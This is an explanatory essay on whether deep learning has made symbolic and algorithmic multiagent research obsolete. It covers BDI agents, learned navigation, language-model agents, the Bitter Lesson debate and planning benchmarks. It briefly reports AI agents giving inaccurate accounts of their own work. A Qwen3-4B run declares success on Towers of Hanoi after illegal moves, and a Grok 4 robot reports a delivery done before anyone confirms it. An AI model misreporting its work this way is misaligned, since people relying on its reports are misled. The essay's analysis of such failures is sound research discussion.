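# Has machine learning made symbolic and algorithmic multiagent research obsolete, and can learned systems be trusted when they generalise?

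## Designed agents, learned agents and what "obsolete" could mean

A multiagent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment, with common or conflicting goals. Examples include warehouse robots that share aisles and programs that bid against each other for advertising space. Computer scientists have studied such systems since about 1980, mostly by designing them. They wrote down models of the world, proved theorems about the models, and used them to build search procedures, auction rules and reasoning programs. Since the 2010s, much of the progress in AI has come instead from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. In 2021 Maria Gini, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the multiagent community had worked on algorithms and theories and "not much on data", and asked, "Does this mean our work is becoming obsolete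 now that deep learning dominates"? The question appeared in a set of short essays that Endriss, Nowé and colleagues (2021) published as *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* for the twentieth edition of the field's main conference. Gini's answer was "Not so fast", mainly because people cannot easily understand or trust what a machine has learned.

The question is hard to answer as it stands. "Our work" covers several rather different kinds of program, and "obsolete" covers several different complaints.

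### The terms

An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In the standard textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown say that groups of agents are difficult because their members have different information, diverging interests, or both. For example, two delivery robots in one hospital may share a goal while each senses only its own corridor. Two bidding programs may receive the same information about an auction but have opposite goals.

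A symbolic method reasons over explicit, human-readable statements about the world, such as "the parcel is in the mail room" or "if the door is locked, fetch the key". An algorithmic method is a designed procedure, such as searching or computing an equilibrium, whose properties can be proved from its definition. A method can be either one without being the other, though people tend to treat them as the same because the same researchers often built both.

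An algorithmic method need not use logic, as a small game shows. A guard can watch only one of two doors, and an intruder can try only one. The intruder gains 3 by getting through an unwatched east door, 1 by getting through an unwatched west door, and nothing if caught. The guard loses whatever the intruder gains. If the guard watches the east door with probability *p*, the intruder gains 3(1 − *p*) on average by trying the east door and *p* by trying the west door. The guard does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 3/4 and an average loss of 3/4. The intruder does best by trying the east door a quarter of the time. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The calculation uses only arithmetic on payoffs, with no reasoning over statements, and a solver for a very large game does the same general sort of arithmetic over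 vastly more situations.

Some designed systems also have to be judged by testing. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, recall MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections using if-then rules of the kind engineers gathered from human experts. Anyone could read the rules, but it took trials, not a proof, to show whether they gave good diagnoses.

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data or experience. Designers and trainers both use the word "policy" for a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Examples include "use the east door three times in four" and a neural network that turns camera images into wheel speeds.

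### One robot, one blocked corridor

The delivery robot is an old textbook example. According to artint.info's *Prototypical Applications*, such a robot has prior knowledge from its designer, past experience, goals, and observations of its surroundings. Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office at the far end of the building. There is a short corridor and a longer route past the kitchen, but today a pallet blocks the short corridor.

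The best-known symbolic agent design is the BDI agent, which a programmer equips with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about the world, desires are the states it is supposed to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan. Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987), in *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, put explicit beliefs, desires and intentions on a mobile robot, and Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, described in general form the loop that such an agent runs.

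It begins with observation. A clerk puts the parcel in the tray and types in the office number, and the software adds both facts to its store of beliefs. Next it chooses a goal: delivery competes with recharging, the battery is fine, so delivery wins. Then it looks for a plan. A programmer has written the plans beforehand, each with a triggering event, a context that must hold, and a body of actions. In AgentSpeak, a common BDI language, two of them might read:

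```
+!deliver(Office) : passable(corridor_1)
     <- drive(corridor_1); hand_over(Office).
+!deliver(Office) : passable(kitchen_route)
     <- drive(kitchen_route); hand_over(Office).
```

Under the first plan, when the robot has the goal of delivering to some office and believes that corridor 1 is passable, it drives along corridor 1 and hands the parcel over. The contexts of both plans hold at this point, so the interpreter takes the plan that comes first and makes it an intention. The robot sets off. Ten metres on, its laser scanner picks up the pallet, and a small translation program responds to the reading by deleting `passable(corridor_1)` from the robot's beliefs. In the reconsideration step, the interpreter drops the intention because it has become impossible, but keeps the desire to deliver the parcel. On the next turn of the loop, only the kitchen plan has a context that holds,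 so the robot turns round.

*Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes a real prototype of roughly this kind, for the tunnels under Carleton University in Ottawa. The robot was the base of a robot vacuum cleaner with a small computer on top. It followed a line on the floor and read QR codes to find its position. When the battery fell to 25%, the agent dropped all its other plans and looked for a docking station. The builders had completed only part of the delivery task, and they could find very few BDI agents that had been run outside simulation.

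Storing intentions separately lets the designer control how readily an agent reconsiders its plans. An agent that rethinks everything at each step may still be calculating when the situation changes again, and one that never rethinks will drive into the pallet. Rao and Georgeff give the example of OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its sequencing agent kept to its chosen landing order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it believed the next one could not meet its assigned time. A change in the wind did not by itself trigger a recalculation.

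All of the BDI robot's knowledge is therefore in statements and plans that a person can read and edit one line at a time, but somebody has to write those lines. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that in most BDI systems the plans are fixed in advance and the agent does not compute new ones, so if the programmer did not write a plan that covers the kitchen, the robot stops at the pallet.

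Now take out the beliefs and the plan library and put in a trained policy. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, trained one for a robot with wheels on its legs. They used reinforcement learning, that is, trial and error with a reward for success. At time *t* the robot receives an observation *o*ₜ and combines it with the earlier observations *H*ₜ₋₁ into an estimate of its situation,

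*ŝ*ₜ = *f*(*o*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁),

and the policy π then gives the action, *a*ₜ = π(*ŝ*ₜ). A classical robot computes *f* by geometry: it rotates and shifts each new view until it fits a common map. Here *f* is a recurrent neural network, which carries a block of numbers forward from each moment to the next, and training determines what the network does with those numbers.

This robot's knowledge is in two places. The network's weights store whatever it learned in training about obstacles and routes in general, and its recurrent memory stores traces of the current trip. When the robot reaches the pallet, the depth image and the numbers in memory change, and the network outputs different motor commands, but no statement changes. Whether those commands take the robot back and round by the kitchen depends largely on whether training included enough similar dead ends.

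The memory is the hard part. Yang and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks remembered the order of events well but were poor at combining views of a place from a moving viewpoint. A modified network improved navigation by 23.5% overall compared with the standard networks, and by 29.6% compared with a learned policy that used an explicit map.

A learned memory can even come to resemble a map. In *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), a four-legged robot explored an unfamiliar outdoor maze while an overhead camera tracked its position. Its policy altered the memory cells along the path it walked and left the cells for unvisited ground at their initial values. The robot also sometimes cut corners or touched the walls. There was no line of code the researchers could edit to fix this, and they could reduce it only with strong penalties.

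*WildOS* (2026) includes an outdoor test much like the pallet story. A robot starts at a fork in front of a fence, and the trail that looks shorter ends at a parked car. The test compares a system that keeps an explicit graph of the places it has explored with a vision-based system that has no such persistent record. A system without some record of this kind may rate the blocked trail as highly on the second visit as on the first.

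The third version of the robot is a language-model agent, which is a large language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can act. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) built one to fetch butter around an office. The model received camera images and a map with a grid over it, reasoned in text, and picked one tool at a time to drive, rotate, take a photo, navigate to a coordinate or send a message. If that robot met the pallet, its next photo would show the obstruction and go into the model's context, the material it works from at that moment. The next tool call might send the robot past the kitchen, or might ask a colleague to move the pallet, an option nobody has to write down beforehand.

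Here the knowledge is more scattered. General facts about pallets and people are in the model's weights, the events of this trip are in the context, and anything that has to last longer goes into files or a database that the agent can search. Separate software, outside the language model, draws the map and steers along it. The robot that Sharrock and colleagues used came with conventional programs for mapping, obstacle avoidance and path planning. When the researchers limited each move to four metres, so that the model had to plan the stages of a route itself, the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, even when walls were in the way. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, against 95% for people driving the robot with the same tools. Those results are from October 2025, and the models tested are now well out of date.

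In the same study, the agent would at first take its wheeled robot down stairs. It began to avoid them once the team wrote into the instructions that the robot had wheels, so its caution depended on a fact the team had supplied. The team added that nobody could list every such constraint for a more complicated machine. BDI programmers have much the same difficulty with plans.

Suppose, finally, that a caretaker announces that corridor 1 will be closed until Friday. The BDI agent changes one belief now and another on Friday. The trained policy has no input for the announcement, so the robot has to go and look, unless its makers add an input and retrain it. The language-model agent can take the sentence directly as input, but Bădică and colleagues point out that this falls short of telling it something in the old sense. The model uses the fact during the session, but its weights don't change,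 so the next session starts without the fact unless an external store has kept it.

### From distributed AI to language-model agents

The three robots are in roughly historical order. At a London meeting in February 2020, Michael Wooldridge, one of the field's best-known researchers, described how the field began. *The UK Multi-Agent Systems Symposium*, a participant's account of that meeting, dates the community from the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence, held at MIT's Endicott House in June 1980. Early work was mostly about how several programs could split up a problem and pass messages about it. BDI agents followed, along with growing interest in negotiation and auctions, where the agents need not share goals. In 2002 three conferences, AA, ICMAS and ATAL, merged into AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, which first met in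 Bologna.

Wooldridge called the years from 1994 to 2010 the field's prime and the decade after that its "mid-life crisis". In that second period, deep neural networks learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, and then AlphaGo mastered Go, while multiagent researchers felt they had nothing of comparable impact to show. Language-model agents spread quickly from 2023, as did the word "agentic", often among developers with no connection to AAMAS. Bădică and colleagues worry that such rapid growth encourages people to abandon decades of established principles without having understood them.

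### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the older work obsolete could mean any of four things:

1. The old method is no longer the best performer.
2. The old problem has gone away.
3. The old theory is no longer necessary for analysing or checking systems.
4. Practitioners no longer use the work.

A method can be obsolete in one of these senses but not another, and evidence of one kind of obsolescence is often poor evidence of the others.

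Claims about performance need to specify a task and a measure. For example, in the navigation result above, a learned memory beat an explicit map on long routes, with a learned policy controlling the robot in both cases. That is evidence against one use of maps, but it does not show how a complete classical planner would have done, or which robot would perform better in the worst case.

Machine learning has removed some problems. The builders of expert systems struggled to get rules out of specialists' heads, and language models have made this unnecessary for a great deal of everyday knowledge, though people still have to supply some of it. Other problems remain however the agents are built. Two robots cannot pass each other in a corridor one robot wide, for example. Victor Lesser, another contributor to the essays that Endriss and colleagues collected, observed that the balance between how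 much information an agent can generate and how much it can transmit has not changed very much, so many systems will still have to act on partial information.

The two-door example also illustrates the claim about theory. Suppose a guard learns from experience to watch the east door 60% of the time. It may do well against the intruders it met in training. But an intruder who notices the pattern and always tries the east door gains 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, whereas the equilibrium strategy would have limited the loss to 0.75. Even if the guard was trained without game theory, its owner still needs game theory to work out how much an opponent could gain.

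Use is the least clear of the four. Gini conceded that decades of work on agent architectures had "not produced many systems in real use". Michael Luck argued in the same collection that agents had been in use all along under other names, for instance in trading systems whose owners kept quiet for commercial advantage. Wooldridge's example was the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a set of auction rules from economic theory that multiagent researchers took up and that online advertising now uses widely. A count of products labelled "multiagent" would miss these uses. Agiollo and Omicini complain of an "eliminativism" among people who build agents on machine learning, who increasingly ignore notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary, but this neglect doesn't prove that the notions are useless.

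The BDI agent is probably the clearest example of something that is obsolete in one sense but not in another. Language models handle open-ended requests in ordinary English far better than a library of hand-written plans does. But any agent that acts for more than a few minutes still has to decide when to give up a plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) uses the BDI scheme to work out where a language-model agent needs checks. It recommends a filter before a candidate goal becomes a commitment, a monitor that tracks whether the conditions for the plan still hold, and a rule for how often to plan again. Checks like these could have helped one of the robots in Sharrock and colleagues' study. Controlled by the model Grok 4, it sent a message that the butter had arrived and left for its dock six seconds later, before anyone had confirmed taking the butter.

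## The argument over whether data and computing power replace designed methods

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the best-known case that computing power beats human design in the long run. Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and drew the lesson from 70 years of AI research. The argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers who look slightly further ahead than one project will have vastly more of it.
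2. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge tends to get in the way of using more computation.
3. Search and learning seem to go on improving however much computation researchers give them.
4. Researchers who spend their time on one approach aren't spending it on the other.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that let a program make discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

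The evidence is a series of cases in which researchers backed the wrong approach. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, deep networks have replaced the hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Go researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but programs that combined large-scale search with learning from self-play made that work irrelevant.

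"The Bitter Lesson" is a much stronger argument against hand-written knowledge than against algorithms. Chess is the most interesting case for multiagent research. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive, deep search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. An algorithmic method that people had designed and could prove things about therefore beat hand-coded knowledge of chess. Solvers that compute equilibria benefit from computing power in much the same way. On a faster computer, the method that solved the two-door game can handle a building with thousands of doors. But if a BDI robot's plan library has no plan for the kitchen, a faster computer only lets the robot detect the gap sooner.

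Sutton lists "multiple agents", alongside space, objects and symmetries, among the things programs should work out for themselves. This counts against, for example, a hand-written theory of how rivals think. But his warning is about the contents of minds, and much multiagent theory deals with things outside any agent's mind, such as the rules of an auction. Someone has to set the rules for who wins and what they pay before any bidder, programmed or trained, can take part. A search could propose those rules, but someone would still have to choose its objective.

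The argument also generalises from a handful of fields, most of which have a clear measure of success and plenty of practice material. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, with the rules determining who won each one, but two companies can't repeat a merger negotiation a million times. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agreed that general methods with more computing power keep winning, but asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for that to continue.

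### Brooks and the total cost

About a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human design work had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. His main example is the convolutional neural network, the type behind the early breakthroughs in image labelling. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so engineers designed these networks to apply the same small filter at every position. A 3 × 3 pixel filter has nine weights to learn, whereas learning a separate filter for each position in a 100 × 100 image would take about 90,000. Brooks thought it pointless to make a network learn from data what its designers already knew.

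Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks keep. The two agree on the facts but disagree about how much human work to count. For Sutton, convolution is a tiny amount of built-in structure compared with what it replaced. Brooks also counts the rest of the human work, including designing the network and the training regime and creating huge sets of labelled pictures. A commenter under Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does fairly well by that test, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. A plan library does badly, because it excludes every good plan that the programmer didn't think of.

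Brooks's other objections, about money and electricity, have proved less accurate as forecasts. Brooks expected slower progress in hardware to make Sutton's approach impractical, but companies bought far more chips and the models kept improving. Electricity use still matters for large groups of machines. Brooks estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. At that rate, 400 warehouse robots would use a megawatt for computing alone, which is a good reason to use designed planners, which need little computing power, for the tasks they do well.

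### Would better models make agent structure unnecessary?

The same dispute now arises over the software that engineers build around language models, for example to divide roles, fix the sequence of steps, or separate planners from checkers. If the Bitter Lesson holds here too, stronger models will make most of this software unnecessary.

There is a good case that data and computing power will replace designed methods. Much of the structure in systems that use several model calls exists because models have had trouble with long tasks. In a discussion published in August by the AI news and commentary site AIhub (2025), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University explained that engineers divide the work because a single model doing the whole job builds up material in its context and starts to confuse one thing with another. Chess programmers used human knowledge for a similar reason, because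 it let their programs manage with less search. Once a model can handle a long context well, the divisions between calls are as useless as the old chess knowledge, and each handover is one more place to lose information.

Hand-built structure can also limit a good model. In the corridor example, a language-model agent could ask a colleague to move the pallet, but not if an engineer had restricted it to choosing between two routes. Botti (2025) defends the older agent research at length in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, yet accepts that a model that can break an arbitrary instruction into steps is a major advance over a BDI agent with a fixed library of plans.

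Data and computing power may also replace designed methods for coordinating agents. Victor Lesser, who had worked on coordination for decades, wrote in the collection by Endriss and colleagues that recent results in deep reinforcement learning had surprised him. With enough experience, the agents could learn what limited information to pass to each other, which had been a classic design problem.

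Engineers have already automated some of the design. With DSPy, a tool that Dietterich described in the AIhub discussion, the engineer specifies the inputs and outputs of each model call, and the software tunes all the prompts. A sufficiently capable model could design the rest, creating roles, message formats and tests for a single job and discarding them afterwards. The system would still have structure, but nobody would have built it by hand. This is probably the best version of the case for replacing designed methods, and language models already write enough software to make it plausible.

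The argument that data and computing power can replace designed methods works for structure that makes up for a weakness in the model, but some structure has a different purpose. A company sets a spending limit on its purchasing agent to cap what a mistake can cost, and a limit the agent can rewrite gives little protection. When two companies' agents bargain, making both cleverer doesn't bring their interests closer together.

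Sanmay Das of Virginia Tech gave the AIhub panel an example from before language models. Two booksellers' programs were pricing the same old biology textbook. One set its price 10% above the other's, and the other set its price at 99% of the first's. Either rule is sensible by itself, but together they multiply the price by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089 each round, so a $50 book passes $17 million, the figure Das remembered, after about 150 rounds. A clever model would probably detect something odd well before then, but anyone who writes down the two rules can see without any data that the price will keep rising, because the product is greater than 1.

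Michael Littman of Brown University told the same panel that better models would not make the problems of agent research trivial. His example was Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude that ran a small shop and was talked into stocking tungsten cubes. Anthropic's staff thought the faults were fixable, but to Littman the fixes sounded like problems agent researchers had been trying to solve for decades. One shop run by a 2025 model is weak evidence about what later models can do, but better evidence that fluent conversation and good decisions are separate abilities.

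### Agent researchers on their own record

Agent researchers have often judged their own achievements harshly. Dignum and Dignum (2020), in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, listed e-commerce, web services, serious games and social simulation as areas where agents should have been useful but had not delivered. They partly blamed the tools. Nobody outside the field could simply pick up and use an agent platform, whereas anyone could download a deep learning package and quickly start on a real problem.

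Better tools could fix that, but Dignum and Dignum also criticised the methods. Programs in BDI languages became convoluted, because many actions are easier to write as ordinary procedures. Video-game characters looked like an ideal use, since they need goals and consistent behaviour, but the theory did not cover how to steer a body through a virtual world. Researchers had also talked for years about open systems, in which agents by different designers decide for themselves whether to join, but had produced only proofs of concept.

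Wooldridge gave his "mid-life crisis" talk the same year. *The UK Multi-Agent Systems Symposium* records an attendee's impression that the field knew of its applications but had no selling point, or "killer app" in Wooldridge's phrase.

Wooldridge and Virginia Dignum later chaired the chapter on agents in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). They cited some successes. US airports and ports had used game theory to allocate scarce security resources, automated trading systems carried out most of the trades on the world's markets, and agent-based models had helped people study financial contagion and epidemics. They also wrote that multiagent reinforcement learning had become the field's biggest area but seemed to lack a clear vision, direction or application. Designed and learned methods both suffered from a shortage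 of applications, so that shortage can't show by itself that learned methods had beaten designed ones.

### Trust, values and hybrids

Gini's "Not so fast" was mainly an argument about trust. In the collection by Endriss and colleagues, Gini added that machine learning results are hardest to trust when someone tries to generalise from them, and that data alone would not do everything people need. Gini also said that AI systems do not detect the limits of their knowledge, and that researchers had recognised this since MYCIN. MYCIN ran on hand-written rules, so the problem is older than deep learning.

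Dignum and Dignum defended agents on different grounds in 2020. They argued that many decisions come with little data and depend on the values of the people involved. Their example is an 87-year-old with heart problems deciding whether to have chemotherapy for bone cancer. The treatment might add a year of life, but the patient would be too ill to see family for most of it, and the patient's partner may want to try everything. The system has to ask each of them what matters to them. This was a fair objection to the classifiers of 2020, but language models can now hold that conversation, so the example no longer separates designed from learned methods very well. How to weigh the partner's wishes against the patient's is still a question of values, which increasing a model's size doesn't settle.

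Lesser expected hybrids, at least in the near future, with deep learning in some parts and symbolic reasoning in others. Lesser thought it would take a long time to settle where to draw the boundary, since deep learning had already done more than expected. Lesser also admitted that after forty years the field still had no comprehensive theory that could explain and predict how well a distributed system would perform. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the old theory for analysing new systems.

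### Credit and performance

By 2025 many companies wanted to build agents, often without having heard of the researchers who had studied them. Botti objected first to the new vocabulary, arguing that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents, that "multiagentic" adds nothing to "multiagent", and that "agentic AI agents" is redundant. This complaint about credit and clarity may well be justified, but the name doesn't affect how well a system works.

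Botti's claim that builders who ignore the older research will repeat its mistakes would matter more. Botti's examples include teams of language-model agents that got stuck asking each other questions in a loop. Botti thinks game theory or research on coordination could often explain this behaviour, but reports no experiment. A convincing one would give the same jobs to two teams that differ only in whether they use an established coordination method.

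Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University told the AIhub panel of hearing about a recent paper that reinvented the Contract Net, a method from 1980 in which one agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the first agent awards a contract. Kraus complained that the newcomers were wasting time. The case shows that the problem of handing out tasks had not gone away. It doesn't show a loss of performance, because the newcomers' system should work about as well as if they had read the old papers.

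Dietterich doubted that most of the new systems were agents at all. In his view, a chain of model calls has no more autonomy than any other computer program, so its builders may have more to learn from software engineering than from AAMAS. The industry is large enough to include some products that fit Botti's view and others that fit Dietterich's. Dietterich did see one strong reason to divide a system into narrow parts, which is that there is almost no other way to hope to prove it correct.

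Das thought the agent researchers would have to change too. Nobody at AAMAS had predicted language models, and much of the older work assumes that agents have explicit models of the world. Kraus was delighted that somebody had solved the language problem. She proposed giving language-model agents the field's algorithms as tools, so that strategy and decisions would still come from designed methods.

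Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, come closest to arguing that neglect of the older work makes systems worse. They list ten ideas from agent research, including negotiation, reputation and voting, and judge that current agentic systems either lack them or have only rough versions. They worry most that nobody can guarantee what a language model will do. A model that booked sensible flights for one conference may book the return flight from the next for the morning of its last day, because that ticket is on sale. Other agents may act on the bad booking before anyone notices, and somebody then has to find and undo everything that followed, so an agent that stopped to ask would do less harm. They would therefore start with a conventional agent and let a language model handle the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks the results.

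The flight example is hypothetical, and a good record is evidence about future performance, though not a guarantee. Engineers use many components that fail at a known low rate. The argument is strongest where errors spread from one agent to the next and are hard to undo.

Dignum and Dignum also give an example in which someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent doesn't have the arrival time, so it asks the visitor and gives the reason for the question. Traditional agent systems have separate request types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", so the sender can avoid this embarrassment by choosing the first. An English sentence can carry the same distinction, but only if the writer remembers to include it or the model infers that discretion is wanted.

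Wooldridge (2026) was more optimistic in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, a keynote at AAMAS in May. Wooldridge said language models had given "new life to our old dream" of a team of expert programs that cooperate on problems too hard for any one of them. The example was DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for scientific problems with exactly the structure that researchers had envisaged decades earlier. Co-Scientist is good evidence that the old design is still useful, but DeepMind could have arrived at it without the old literature, as the people who reinvented the Contract Net apparently did.

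### What researchers expected in 2025

The AAAI report also includes a survey of 475 people from the wider research community, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Slightly over 55%, or roughly 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more, and the other 38.2% said a quarter or less.

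The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported this as the view of over 60% of researchers. But 61.8% of 55% is about 34%, so only around a third of the people who took the survey expressed it. Those who chose to answer the questions on reasoning may also think better of symbolic methods than their colleagues do, since 79% of them called the topic relevant to their own research. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on robots and other embodied AI, warns of the same kind of self-selection there.

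"Half symbolic" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to half the code, half the computing time or half the decisions. Only 23.7% of the respondents thought a process needed a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a large symbolic share. The finding that 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important is probably more reliable.

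The most widely quoted figure concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Someone can hold that opinion without expecting BDI agents or auction theory to help, because what is missing might be a new way of learning.

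A survey like this shows what researchers believed, and perhaps what they would choose to work on. It is much weaker evidence about what will work, particularly when some respondents have spent their careers on one of the answers. The opinions also date from early 2025 or before, and the models and the software around them have changed a great deal since. Tests of particular methods on particular problems deserve more weight.

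## Planning a sequence of actions: search algorithms and language models

Planning is a good place to begin comparing designed and learned methods, because a computer can check whether a plan works. The BDI robot in the blocked corridor could only pick from plans a programmer had written. A planner is a program that works out new plans. If someone specifies how the corridors connect and what the robot can do, the planner can find the kitchen route by itself.

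### How a classical planner works

In classical planning, a state is a set of facts, for example that the robot is in the mail room and the parcel is in the tray. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definitions. A sequence of actions is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and an executable sequence is a valid plan if it reaches the goal. Most researchers describe states, actions and goals in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

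The traditional test case is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
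| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

Suppose block C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal in two actions, but it leaves A under both other blocks, so the hand has to take B off again to reach A.

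Three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, so a computer could try them all, but ten blocks can be arranged in about 59 million. Planning programs therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each arrangement is from the goal, to decide which to explore first. Experts used to design heuristics by hand, but language models can now write some that match or beat theirs, according to *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026).

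A simple heuristic for this puzzle counts two actions for every block that is in the wrong place or rests on a block that is, and one for a block in the hand. It never overestimates, because the hand has to lift each of those blocks and set it down at least once. The search method A* always continues from the state with the lowest total of actions so far plus estimated actions to come:

1. All three blocks have to move, so the estimate at the start is 6. The hand can pick up B or unstack C, and either gives a total of 1 + 5 = 6.
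2. With B in the hand, the only options are to put it on C or back on the table. Both leave three blocks to move, for a total of 2 + 6 = 8, so the search sets this branch aside.
3. With C in the hand, putting it on the table leaves only A and B to move, and the total is 2 + 4 = 6. Putting C on B or back on A gives 8.
4. With all the blocks on the table, picking up A or B gives 3 + 3 = 6. But B isn't on C yet, so wherever A goes, it will have to move again, and the total rises to 8.
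5. The hand picks up B and stacks it on C (4 + 2), picks up A (5 + 1), and stacks A on B (6 + 0).

The plan has six actions. The first estimate had already shown that every plan needs at least six, so no shorter one exists.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if its plans have the lowest possible cost. A* with a heuristic that never overestimates is all three on a problem like this. Many practical planners give up optimality for speed. LAMA, the planner researchers most often compare with language models, first looks for any valid plan, then searches for better ones. Completeness doesn't limit how long the search takes, so a complete planner can still run out of time or memory on a big problem.

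The guarantees also hold only for the model that the planner is given. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) describes a robot arm that had to stack blocks in a certain order to avoid a collision. A classical solver searched correctly but produced a plan that broke this rule, because its older version of PDDL could not express it. When the researchers ran a sequence with the same fault on a real arm, the blocks collided. A language model trained on problems with safety rules got the order right, although its training plans came from another classical planner, OPTIC, which does accept such rules.

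### How a language model produces a plan

A language model writes a plan the same way it writes any other text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the request and everything written so far, picks one, and repeats. This procedure has no step that looks up an action's preconditions.

In the three-block puzzle, a model might write: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The third action is illegal because A is still underneath C, even though each line looks like part of a real Blocksworld plan and the two stacking actions are the ones the goal mentions.

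*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a longer example, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a pile of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks need 2⁷ − 1 = 127 moves. The model's first 22 moves were correct, but it then illegally put disk 5 on disk 3 and continued for 40 more moves. Its output claimed success at move 63, the number of moves needed for six disks.

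Such plans usually fail because they contain an illegal action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. Under each of six prompting methods, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each. All four are now old, and none was trained to reason at length.

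A model can fail in this way even if it contains the relevant information. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that the internal representations of networks trained on valid plans distinguished legal from illegal actions, but the networks' output probabilities did not.

Reasoning models do better because they write out long working before they answer, and can use it to keep track of the state. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries of this working from Gemini 3 Pro. In one problem, where the goal was to put block b3 on block b16, the model listed the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16, planned to clear them from the top down, and then checked its list against the starting state. Across all the problems it solved, it used about 47 tokens of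 working for each step of the shortest plan. The working looks a lot like a procedure carried out in text, but the model learned the procedure in training, and nothing guarantees that it will follow it correctly.

### Renaming the blocks

Blocksworld appears in many textbooks, so a model could do well by reproducing typical plans from memory. The renaming test checks for this by replacing the names of the objects, actions and facts with misleading words or random strings, while keeping the structure of the problem the same. For example, "unstack C from A" might become "xk41 q7 m2".

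A symbolic planner's search does not depend on the names. With every name changed consistently, the table of actions above has the same entries in the same places, each state leads to the same next states, and A* goes through the same five steps. (A program that breaks ties alphabetically might look at them in a different order.)

The test became well known through PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and others at Arizona State University developed in 2022. *PlanBench* (2022) reported initial tests of GPT-4 and an instruction-following version of GPT-3, and called the models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". The problems were small. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they had at most five blocks, and most had solutions of eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary test, people found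 the shortest plan only 70% of the time.

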